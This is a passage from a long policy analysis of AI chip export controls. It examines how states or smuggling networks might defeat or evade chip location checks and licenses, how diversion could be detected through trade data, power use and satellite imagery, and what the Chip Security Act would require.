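Making the flaw ten times more expensive to find adds $450 million to the attacker's costs, which would stop most smuggling networks but not a state. This added cost matters less to a state with more chips, because F, the cost of finding the flaw, is spread over all of them. Making c, the cost of the attack per chip, ten times higher adds $1.35 billion for 50,000 chips and $13.5 billion for 500,000. A defense against a state can therefore be breakable, as long as it makes c large and leaves no flaw that works on every chip.

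It is harder to say how large c, the cost of the attack per chip, must be to deter a state. If the attack costs as much as the chip, the state pays double, but it may consider that a good deal. Sellers in mainland China were reportedly asking more than $100,000 per H200 in October 2026, so some buyers there may value such a chip at over three times the 2025 price of an H100. By that measure, c would have to approach $70,000 before cost alone deterred a state.

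Ruined chips and slow work could raise the cost further. If the attack destroys one chip in five, the state has to divert 62,500 chips to end up with 50,000, and the extra 12,500 cost about $390 million. If each chip takes a day at a specialized workstation, 100 workstations need 500 days to treat all 50,000. If each chip takes a week, they need almost ten years, and the chips will be obsolete long before then. A state could build 1,000 workstations, but it would also have to find and train people to run them.

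Ansari thinks that attacking thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for very capable attackers. This is probably right if c, the cost of attacking each chip, is in the tens of thousands of dollars. It is wrong if c is $3,000, because a state could then attack 50,000 chips for about an eighth of the chips' price. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably get past the best protective enclosures now available, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost, which has not been measured, matters more here than whether a state can break into one chip.

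Ansari worries more about a state tampering with a chip's design or manufacture, since one hidden change could affect a whole production run. This would be a one-time break, arranged in advance. It would be hard, but not necessarily impossible, for China to do this to Nvidia, whose chips are made in Taiwan. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none gives enough protection alone. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. If the change is in every chip, inspecting one could reveal it, but the inspector would have to recognize a tiny alteration among billions of transistors.

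### Could smugglers get hold of a state's break?

A smuggling network that could never pay for F might not have to, because once a state has found a one-time break, a copy costs very little. With the figures in the table, a network that got the $500 million break for nothing could use it on 10,000 chips for $1 million. The network would then be as capable as the state against that model of chip, and the system would no longer be safe against anyone, even if its designers thought only states could defeat it.

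A state might share a break on purpose. If its developers depend on smuggled chips, it benefits when the networks that supply them can order again without raising suspicion. It could also lose control of the break through a leak or an employee who sells it. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in a type of protection that stops a chip from running without certain secret software. An attacker who obtained that software once could unlock every device, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

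This is an argument about incentives, and Petrie and Aarne document no case of a state passing such a break to smugglers. States also have reason to keep a break to themselves, because the more people use it, the more likely the chip maker is to notice and, if the flaw is in software, fix it. A hardware flaw is usually permanent, so a state that found one would have less reason to keep it secret.

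Per-chip attacks spread much less easily, because the recipient needs equipment and trained people as well as instructions. A state could use its own laboratories to treat chips for smuggling networks, but each chip would take up capacity the state could have used for its own. A large c therefore limits states directly and helps keep smaller diverters from catching up with them.

### Why attack the chip at all?

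A state can block its chips' replies to the location system and start training, which avoids both F and c. The system will show that thousands of chips have stopped replying, and investigators may work out roughly where they went, but the chips will run as well as before.

Being noticed does have a price, which we can call S. It includes the future shipments that the state loses, the higher prices that its remaining suppliers charge, and any sanctions. A state that cares only about cost will choose the cheaper of the two options, so its cost is whichever is smaller:

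F + N × c, or S

Suppose a state hopes to divert another 100,000 chips over the next two years, and being noticed would add $10,000 to the price of each. S is then $1 billion. If false replies cost $55 million, the state will fake them. If better hardware raises that cost to $1.55 billion, the state will go silent instead and lose $1 billion. The better hardware has cost the state $945 million, but the 50,000 chips are still training a model. Making the hardware harder to attack would then gain nothing, because the state has stopped attacking it.

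For a state that already has all the chips it expects to get, S is close to zero, and so is the value of protecting the key. A government that expects the United States to tighten its rules anyway could easily be in this position. S is much higher for a state that gets large legal shipments that Washington could cut off. China was in between in late 2026. Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for it, but Beijing was holding most of them back, which suggests it would not mind much if they stopped coming.

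Private buyers can also stop their chips from reporting their location, but a state can do this for longer and with more chips because it doesn't need a bank, a landlord or a foreign police force to ignore what it is doing. A company that trains on such chips in China, by contrast, relies on the government to leave it alone.

### How would an operating license stop silent chips?

A chip that needs an operating license works only while its permission keeps being renewed, whereas one with an ordinary location check works until somebody stops it. CNAS proposed such licenses in 2024, partly to deal with owners who refuse legally required verification. Petrie explains that permission has to be renewed because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip if nobody knows where it is and its owner has disconnected it from the internet.

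O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into three parts:

1. The license is a signed message that allows one particular chip to do a certain amount of work.
2. A meter in the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another license.

Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license, so there is a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips. But an AI chip license has to withstand much more effort to bypass it, because a state that succeeds gets a training cluster rather than the small savings available to an Intel customer.

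Shorter licenses limit how much training a state can do on diverted chips. If the chips have just received 90-day licenses and keep them in transit, the state can do most of a 100-day training run before the chips stop. With seven-day licenses, it could do at most 7%. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power, so a chip that is unplugged and shipped to another country arrives with none. If licenses are very short, a network failure could stop an honest owner's whole data center. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses another way.

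A license does not show where a chip is. In Petrie's design, the chip's request would probably go through its owner, so a front company in Malaysia could request licenses for chips in China. The licensing authority therefore still needs a location check. Each mechanism covers the other's main weakness, since the check detects that a chip has moved and the license deters owners from avoiding the check.

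*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and having a licensed phone company run a small cell at each approved site. Each time the chip passes a timed check, it receives a short "lease" to keep computing. If the checks stop, even because the owner has cut the radio link, the lease runs out and the chip halts.

Since an honest chip fails about one check in a thousand, a failed check only pauses the chip until it next passes. The system flags a chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks, which an honest chip would do by chance in about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks. In simulations, the system rejected every attempt to pass a check from 300 km farther away. With ordinary 5G, every attempt failed only once the attacker was 2,000 km away.

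These results come from simulations with one chip per cell, whereas a real cell might serve thousands. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that the chip's package resists tampering. That is reasonable for a study of radio timing, but resisting tampering is the hardest part of the problem when the adversary is a state.

Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative, because countries that import chips would be giving the United States or its companies the power to switch off their data centers. Some foreign buyers might prefer a slower Huawei chip to an Nvidia chip that needs Washington's permission every few days.

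### Would better packaging or fingerprints help?

O'Gara and colleagues call packaging tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could afford to defeat it. Tamper-resistant packaging keeps out only attackers with smaller budgets.

Tamper-evident packaging, which only records that an attack has happened, is more practical than either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within one to five years but warns that it also needs enforcement. It would suit a treaty under which countries let inspectors examine their chips, which is the setting Ansari considers. It does little about diverted chips, because no inspector will see them. It could still help with chips that stay in the approved country, for example by showing that someone has opened one to make a decoy.

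A package can also wipe the chip's keys or permanently disable the chip when someone opens it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such an enclosure, meant to withstand attacks by states, but acknowledges that several technical problems remain. Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their study, four products held the top rating under the American certification scheme for these devices.

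AI chips are harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. It also has to avoid false alarms. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in 100 years, a cluster of 50,000 would lose 500 chips a year, more than twice as many as to ordinary breakdowns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that protection against tampering works in practice, and O'Gara and colleagues said a year later that existing methods had not been extensively tested on high-performance chips.

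Tee and Happel propose replacing stored keys with fingerprints based on the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run a program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and record the results. A landmark server would later send the chip one of these seeds and check both the fingerprint it returned and how long the fingerprint took to arrive. The server would use each seed only once, so the chip's owner could not reuse an old answer.

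They tested this on 24 H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each combination of chip and seed, or 480 runs. They used eight of the ten runs to register a chip and the other two to identify it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs identified it every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

That is a good result for a first test, but far from a working system. At the lower end of the interval, one round of checks on 50,000 chips would produce 750 mistakes. Repeating the check would catch many of these, but Tee and Happel expect that larger fleets would need more measurements to stay this accurate. They also haven't shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip has traveled, aged or run at a different temperature.

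Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. A 1% change in running time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back, so an owner who made the program run 1% faster could hide a move from Tokyo to Shanghai. Tee and Happel recognize that variation and speedups would weaken the check. Even a perfect fingerprint would not help against a silent chip, which never sends one.

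### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip to resist attackers with physical access. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data, and allow it only with a current license. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts of the chip around them.

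At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks store no secret that an attacker could steal, because they can only verify the authority's signature, not produce one.

The aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, which suits the goal of constraining frontier training. An attacker who unlocks a few chips after months of work has not defeated the system. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker must disable 5,000. If each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding without harming the chip, only about 0.7% of chips survive all 5,000 attempts. The attacker would need more than 7 million chips to end up with 50,000, which makes c in the cost formula very large.

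However, this assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all 10,000 shared a design mistake, an attacker would only have to work out how to exploit it once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different designs on the same chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography. The key that signs the licenses is also a shared weakness, because a thief could use it to license any number of chips. Stealing it would take the skills of an intelligence service rather than those of a chip laboratory. Petrie would require several parties to approve each license and use different keys for different batches, so that one theft would not unlock every chip.

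Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block with proper protection against physical attacks. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but the idea may still work, because blocks four times as large would use only 2% of an H100's transistors, and a manufacturer could also include fewer blocks. A more serious limitation is that the blocks exist only as a design, and Ansari says off-switches of this kind still need research and development.

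### How far can anyone trust the hardware?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about security features built into AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study for the research organization RAND that draws partly on interviews with 18 experts, they conclude that these features have severe, unsolved security problems. They report that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies' chips several times. If that continues, F could be low enough that finding a one-time break wouldn't require a state.

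Some of the causes are commercial. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and extra security can slow a chip down or delay its release. Manufacturers also usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An update might be enough to fix a software flaw in a location check, but a flaw in Petrie's blocks could last as long as the chips.

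Their judgment covers more than location checks. They are mainly interested in chips that can prove to a rival government what they have computed, which is much more complicated than signing a reply or checking a license. They expect complex or changing mechanisms to be especially vulnerable, and they concede that existing ones may turn out to be secure enough. Petrie's blocks are simple, and he designed them so that a single failure would not matter, which partly answers the criticism. Nobody can say whether that is enough until someone has built the blocks and skilled people have tried to break them.

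Chips also need stronger hardware security if they require licenses, because a state can't use them until it defeats the lock and so has reason to spend heavily on defeating it. If the chips work without a license, the state can stop them from reporting their location and has little reason to attack a well-protected key. Licenses are therefore the only one of these defenses that could stop a state from using chips that don't report, but they also have the greatest need for the kind of security that Baker and colleagues doubt.

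A simpler version could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware, the basic software built into a device, could make some existing chips require regular authorization. This would be less secure than new hardware, and nobody who has already diverted chips would install it. CNAS suggested early licenses of this kind for exports to places where diversion is likely. They might stop a network or a company without specialists, but a state that physically possessed the chips would have a good chance of bypassing them.

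New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such features to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then stay useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, unlocked chips would stop mattering for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. A state that expected the locks would have good reason to stockpile as many unlocked chips as it could in the meantime.

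## Would the volume give a state's diversion away anyway?

Someone would probably notice if a state diverted enough chips for a frontier training run, even if those chips passed every location check. But in the known cases, diversion generally became public at least nine or ten months after the chips moved, while a run takes about 100 days.

The argument that volume is enough rests on how large the shipment would be. The largest run that late-2026 hardware allows takes about 463,000 B300s. Quartz reports that Jensen Huang has argued Nvidia's servers are easy to track because they weigh nearly two tons. If he meant the racks that hold 72 Blackwell chips, the run would need about 6,400 of them, weighing nearly 13,000 tons. Someone has to build, sell and ship the racks, and the state then has to find about 880 megawatts to run them, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Many of these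 steps happen in foreign factories and ports, and they leave invoices that an attack on a chip's identity key would not hide.

This is basically right, and it explains why so much of the smuggling described earlier eventually came to light. But the evidence that volume leaves is often ambiguous and takes investigators a long time to put together.

### Sales records and customs data

The 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed show that investigators can detect a shortage by comparing what a company bought with what it has, without any special feature in the chips. But Nvidia could count Megaspeed's chips only because Megaspeed let it in, which a state would not do. The count also couldn't show where the missing chips went.

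Malaysia, where Megaspeed had data centers, still didn't know in November 2026. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that the trade minister had said Megaspeed's local unit was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. The minister said this three days before the ministry announced its checks for re-exported chips. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, and data centers there don't have to disclose their users. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of Malaysia, so customs officers can at least ask to see one.

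Those officers catch some shipments. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers declared as computer components. Together with the 30 servers seized that October, they would hold about 800 chips, at eight per server. Epoch AI's central estimate for the number of chips smuggled into China in 2025 alone is 280,000.

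Trade statistics cover much larger flows. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed searching them for unexplained movements of hardware. Juniewicz did this for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

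At $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. With the Super Micro network's mix of models, that is about 180,000 H100e, more than is needed for a 100-day training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. If importers declared black-market prices, the true number could be half as large.

False declarations in Malaysia would explain the gap. The buyers in China have less reason to disguise the servers, because selling them there is legal. But part of the gap could be innocent, because importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. A Malaysian-made server that travels through Hong Kong can therefore count as a Malaysian import in China but not as a Chinese export in Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. The figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling on this route,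 but they don't show who bought the servers.

Unlike private smugglers, a state can also change its own statistics. The Chinese government could leave its shipments out of its published figures or stop publishing the figures, but it could not do the same to Malaysia's.

Malaysia imported $5.33 billion worth of AI chips and similar processors between February and April 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), or about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia expected for the quarter. At $31,000 each, that would be about 170,000 chips, which would need more than 300 megawatts of data-center capacity. An analyst could compare that with what Malaysian operators had built. TrendForce concluded only that the chips' final destination was unclear, and Nvidia's accounts don't show where they went because they list sales by billing address. TrendForce published this in the same weeks that the Super Micro network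 was allegedly shipping fastest, ten months before the charges.

### Plans, purchases and finished models

Chinese companies have sometimes announced their intentions. In July 2025, Quartz reported that they planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. If these were all H100s working together, they could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 126 days. But a company can plan for chips before it has a supplier, so the plans are evidence of demand rather than delivery. Procurement records are better evidence of delivery, but Kondi found only 56 restricted chips in them. A state hiding a large purchase would keep it out of both announced plans and procurement records.

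Finished models can contain evidence too. Before training starts, a chip fills the model with random numbers, and different generations of chips leave slightly different patterns in them. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue recovered traces of these numbers from the published weights of Chinese models, then searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. DePue confirmed two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips.

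This is stronger technical evidence than the anonymous reports about DeepSeek, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips. They could have been in data centers abroad, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*. The patterns also identify the chips that created the starting numbers, and different chips may have done the training. A state could avoid the test by keeping its model secret, and perhaps by creating the starting numbers on a chip it owned legally. Nobody can run the test until training is over.

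### How much power would the chips draw?

Electricity use is harder to conceal than paperwork. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Newer hardware needs less electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100 equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.4 kilowatts each, by the third quarter of 2028.

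| Hardware | Power per H100e | 100,000 H100e | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.3 kW | 130 MW | 190 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Google's Omaha site in 2026 | 1.2 kW | 120 MW | 170 MW | 1,400 MW |
| B300s, from the Colossus 2 estimate | 0.76 kW | 76 MW | 110 MW | 880 MW |
| Google's Omaha site, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 44 MW | 63 MW | 510 MW |

Smugglers don't sell Google's chips, but the trend matters for Nvidia's as well. If it continues, a run of a given size will need less power each year and become easier to hide. The largest runs may still grow fast enough to cancel this out.

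Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI identifies that equipment in satellite images, estimates how much power it can support, and uses permits and the efficiency of available chips to estimate the computing power inside. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because lists of data centers vary in accuracy and completeness.

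*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100e. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-meter building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container.

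The 10-megawatt figure rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that sites under 100 megawatts can go unnoticed even in the United States, where researchers can consult permits for gas turbines.

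### Could a state hide the site?

The simplest way to hide the chips is to spread them across many small sites. A state could fit the 58,000 B300s for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations into 13 sites of 9 megawatts each and connect them with the distributed training methods described earlier. The largest run would need 98 such sites. The desert plans would put 115,000 chips in data centers of about 3,200 chips each, and each data center would draw roughly 4 megawatts if the chips are H100s. Satellites might miss any one of these data centers, but not if they were built close together.

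Small sites are also harder to identify because there are more data centers like them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate probably omits many in China. Electricity records could narrow the search, but a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get them.

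A state could also build somewhere that satellites can't see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on 100,000 H100e underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Other governments would be most likely to notice the site during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Finding it afterwards would be much harder, although maintenance might reveal it. An underground site would be far easier to maintain, and the state could disguise the digging as mining.

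Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how likely it is that someone would find a covert site. They say that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also use Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to derive a rough upper limit on hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A largest-scale run would need about that many, but the unaccounted-for chips surely belong to many different owners, so a single hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely.

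Finding one site may not reveal the scale of the program, even if such a discovery is likely. If each of 13 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 75%. If the chips were split evenly and only one site was found, that would reveal about a thirteenth of them.

People may be more likely than satellite images of cooling towers to expose a state's diversion. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They say it is unclear how well any of these three would work, partly because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If 1,000 people worked on it and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak. But a technician who installs servers may not know that they were smuggled.

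### Would finding the cluster prove diversion?

A state may not need to hide the building. For example, a new 130-megawatt data center in Inner Mongolia could contain 100,000 H100s, B300s with the computing power of about 170,000 H100s, or Huawei chips. Satellite images would show its roofs and cooling equipment, which look much the same in each case. China has hundreds of thousands of legally imported Nvidia chips and even more computing power in domestic ones, so its government could put diverted chips in a publicly known data center and claim they were Huawei's.

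Diversion is easier to prove for Blackwells than for H200s, because the US has not allowed Blackwell sales to China. Even one Blackwell in a mainland data center is strong evidence of diversion. Gigabyte could trace the system in Shanghai because it had the serial number, but the trace accounted for only 72 chips. An H200 is weaker evidence, since some H200s are in China legally. To show that one was diverted, an investigator would need its serial number and a list of the licensed ones.

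American intelligence seems able to identify some users of banned chips without inspectors. According to Сизов, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios cited American intelligence in 2026 when he said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. But identifying a user doesn't establish how many chips it has. Even an analyst who knew exactly how much power the Inner Mongolian site used would be unsure whether it had 100,000 or 170,000 H100e. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and data on China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

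Location records could strengthen the case. If 50,000 B300s in Malaysia stopped replying in March and a site with about the power needed to run them started up in China in June, investigators would have a plausible match. The evidence would still be circumstantial, and the state could deny it.

### How long does exposure take?

| Evidence | When the chips moved | When the public learned of it | Delay |
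|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro network's fastest alleged shipments | April to May 2025 | March 2026 | About 10 months |
| Gigabyte system in Shanghai | After a late-2025 shipment to Malaysia | November 2026 | Up to about a year |
| Malaysian customs gap | 2024 and 2025 | September 2026 | 9 to 32 months |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Unknown, if they were diverted | Counts reported by late 2025, no charges by November 2026 | Unknown |

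Governments sometimes know before the public does. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges. But the table leaves out every scheme that nobody has discovered, and Epoch AI assumes in its central case that these account for about three quarters of smuggled chips. By the time investigators trace a repeat offender's earlier shipments, those chips are already running.

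The delay matters less for a larger run, because collecting the chips takes longer. At its fastest, the Super Micro network allegedly moved about 29,000 H100e in three weeks. That rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China in 2025, so a state would have to match the whole trade to sustain it. If it did, it would have enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations in three weeks and for one of 5 × 10^26 in 15 weeks. Even the larger run could finish about seven months after the first delivery, before most of the exposures in the table.

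At that pace, the state would need 120 weeks of deliveries to collect enough chips for a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, so it would probably be exposed while still collecting them. If the United States then cut off the supply after one year, the state would already have about 500,000 H100e, which could finish the same run in about 230 days instead of 100. The cutoff would keep the cluster below its planned size but might not prevent the run.

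A state could also take over chips already in the country. The 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate could do 4 × 10^27 operations in about 176 days if they all worked together without loss. Many are older models, so the real time would be longer, and their current owners would object. But customs analysts would have nothing to find, because no new shipment would cross a border.

### What can a government do once it knows?

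Cutting the supply is the most direct response. BIS issued the November 2026 license requirements after reports connected companies in Malaysia and Singapore to Chinese imports of restricted chips, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The requirements came 18 months after TrendForce drew attention to Malaysia's imports. One reason for governments to hesitate is the harm to everyone else. Bankers told Teoh that uncertainty about American policy had stalled about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers.

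A state laboratory that already can't buy Blackwells would lose little from sanctions. Washington could instead threaten the whole country's trade or access to finance, but allies would want more proof than a satellite image of a data center before joining in.

Negotiation is more promising for future runs than for one already under way. A government that knew roughly where the cluster was could offer legal chips, or a limit on its own training, in exchange for inspections. But the other state could keep talking until its run had finished. Outsiders can't switch off chips that need no license to operate, except by sabotage or force.

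Location verification could therefore be useful against a state mainly because it is fast. If many chips failed to reply, that would show up within days, whereas customs data and criminal cases take many months. If an early alarm led BIS to cut off the suppliers after 90 days, a state receiving 29,000 H100e every three weeks would have about 124,000, slightly too few for a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations. If the state forged the replies and kept its suppliers for a year, it would have about 500,000. Forgery would gain the state about 380,000 H100e in this example, but only if BIS would otherwise have acted within 90 days, much faster than it did with Megaspeed.

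## Which attacker do current proposals design for, and why do they differ?

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to making location checks compulsory, seems designed to catch smuggling networks and front companies. Researchers who want to verify treaties design checks to withstand states, and the chip industry's main association opposes any mandate. These groups disagree partly about what is technically possible but mostly about what the check is for, and a design that is good enough for export enforcement can be nearly useless for a treaty.

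### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Huizenga gave the vote as 42 to 0 in *UNANIMOUS*. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the bill gained urgency after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder a week before the vote. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators were about to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill.

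Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed to this on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He had never signaled support before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and the earlier versions differ in ways that affect whom the check could catch.

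The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law. "Reliable verification" alone could mean a check that even a state can't fool. No technique feasible in 2026 could guarantee that, so the other conditions lower the standard a lot.

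Huizenga offered a new version for the House defense bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It keeps "reliable verification" but replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with a reference to recommendations that the Commerce Department would send Congress within 210 days. Commerce would therefore have a large say in how reliable the check has to be. It could choose from these methods:

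- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

Only the pings have to involve the chip. A company's own statement would be decent evidence if it came from a large American cloud provider, which has a lot to lose from lying and must also show that it controls the chips securely, but weak evidence if it came from a shell company. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the department could require pings from a startup in Malaysia and accept a signed statement from Microsoft in Ireland.

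The June version doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock tied to location, or physical changes to hardware, and none of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy chips there without a location check and secretly ship them abroad. The FBI's October 2026 case was against the owner of a California company.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 version |
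|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism required | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks to BIS | Required, within 180 days | Required, within 1 year | Optional, within 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Power to require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

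If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the longer deadlines, and points out that Commerce is free to move faster.

### Which tier does the wording imply?

None of these versions specifies which attacker it is meant to stop, so we have to infer it. The methods suggest the target is organized networks, because pings and audits work best against buyers that need repeat deliveries. Huizenga's announcement of the committee vote describes smuggling networks and front companies as the problem, and the June version directs Commerce to look for ways to "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries". That version has no provision for protection against a foreign government's laboratories.

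Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips won't end up with the Chinese military. This may not require designing for a state attacker, because the military could be the final customer without doing any of the smuggling. A check that catches brokers would reduce the military's supply if it buys from them, but would be much less useful if the military took over the smuggling itself.

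The provision for stronger mechanisms could raise the target later. Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, Commerce would have to assess ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each one "at-scale". This cost is the total written earlier as F + N × c. Commerce would have better access to chip makers' data than the researchers who have had to guess it.

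It isn't clear whether Commerce could then require new hardware. The Act's definition of a security mechanism includes hardware, and the June version says only that the Act doesn't *direct* Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes, so a lawyer could argue that Commerce may still choose to. Without new hardware, the later stage would have trouble stopping well-funded private buyers, let alone states.

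### Is a check that smugglers can evade worth having?

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, require only that a check raise the cost of smuggling by more than the check itself costs, so it doesn't have to withstand every attacker. This standard is easy to meet. Their upper estimate for the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, which is the price of about 400 chips at $31,000 each. The check would therefore cost about as much as the chips it stopped if it kept 400 a year out of China, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved several hundred thousand in 2025.

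That is a convincing argument for export enforcement but a weaker one for limiting frontier runs. Suppose a developer has $3 billion and pays $46,500 per smuggled B200, one and a half times the usual price. It gets 64,500 chips, just enough for a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations. If location checks add $5,000, or 11%, to the smuggled price of each chip, it gets about 58,000 chips and the run takes 110 days instead of 100.

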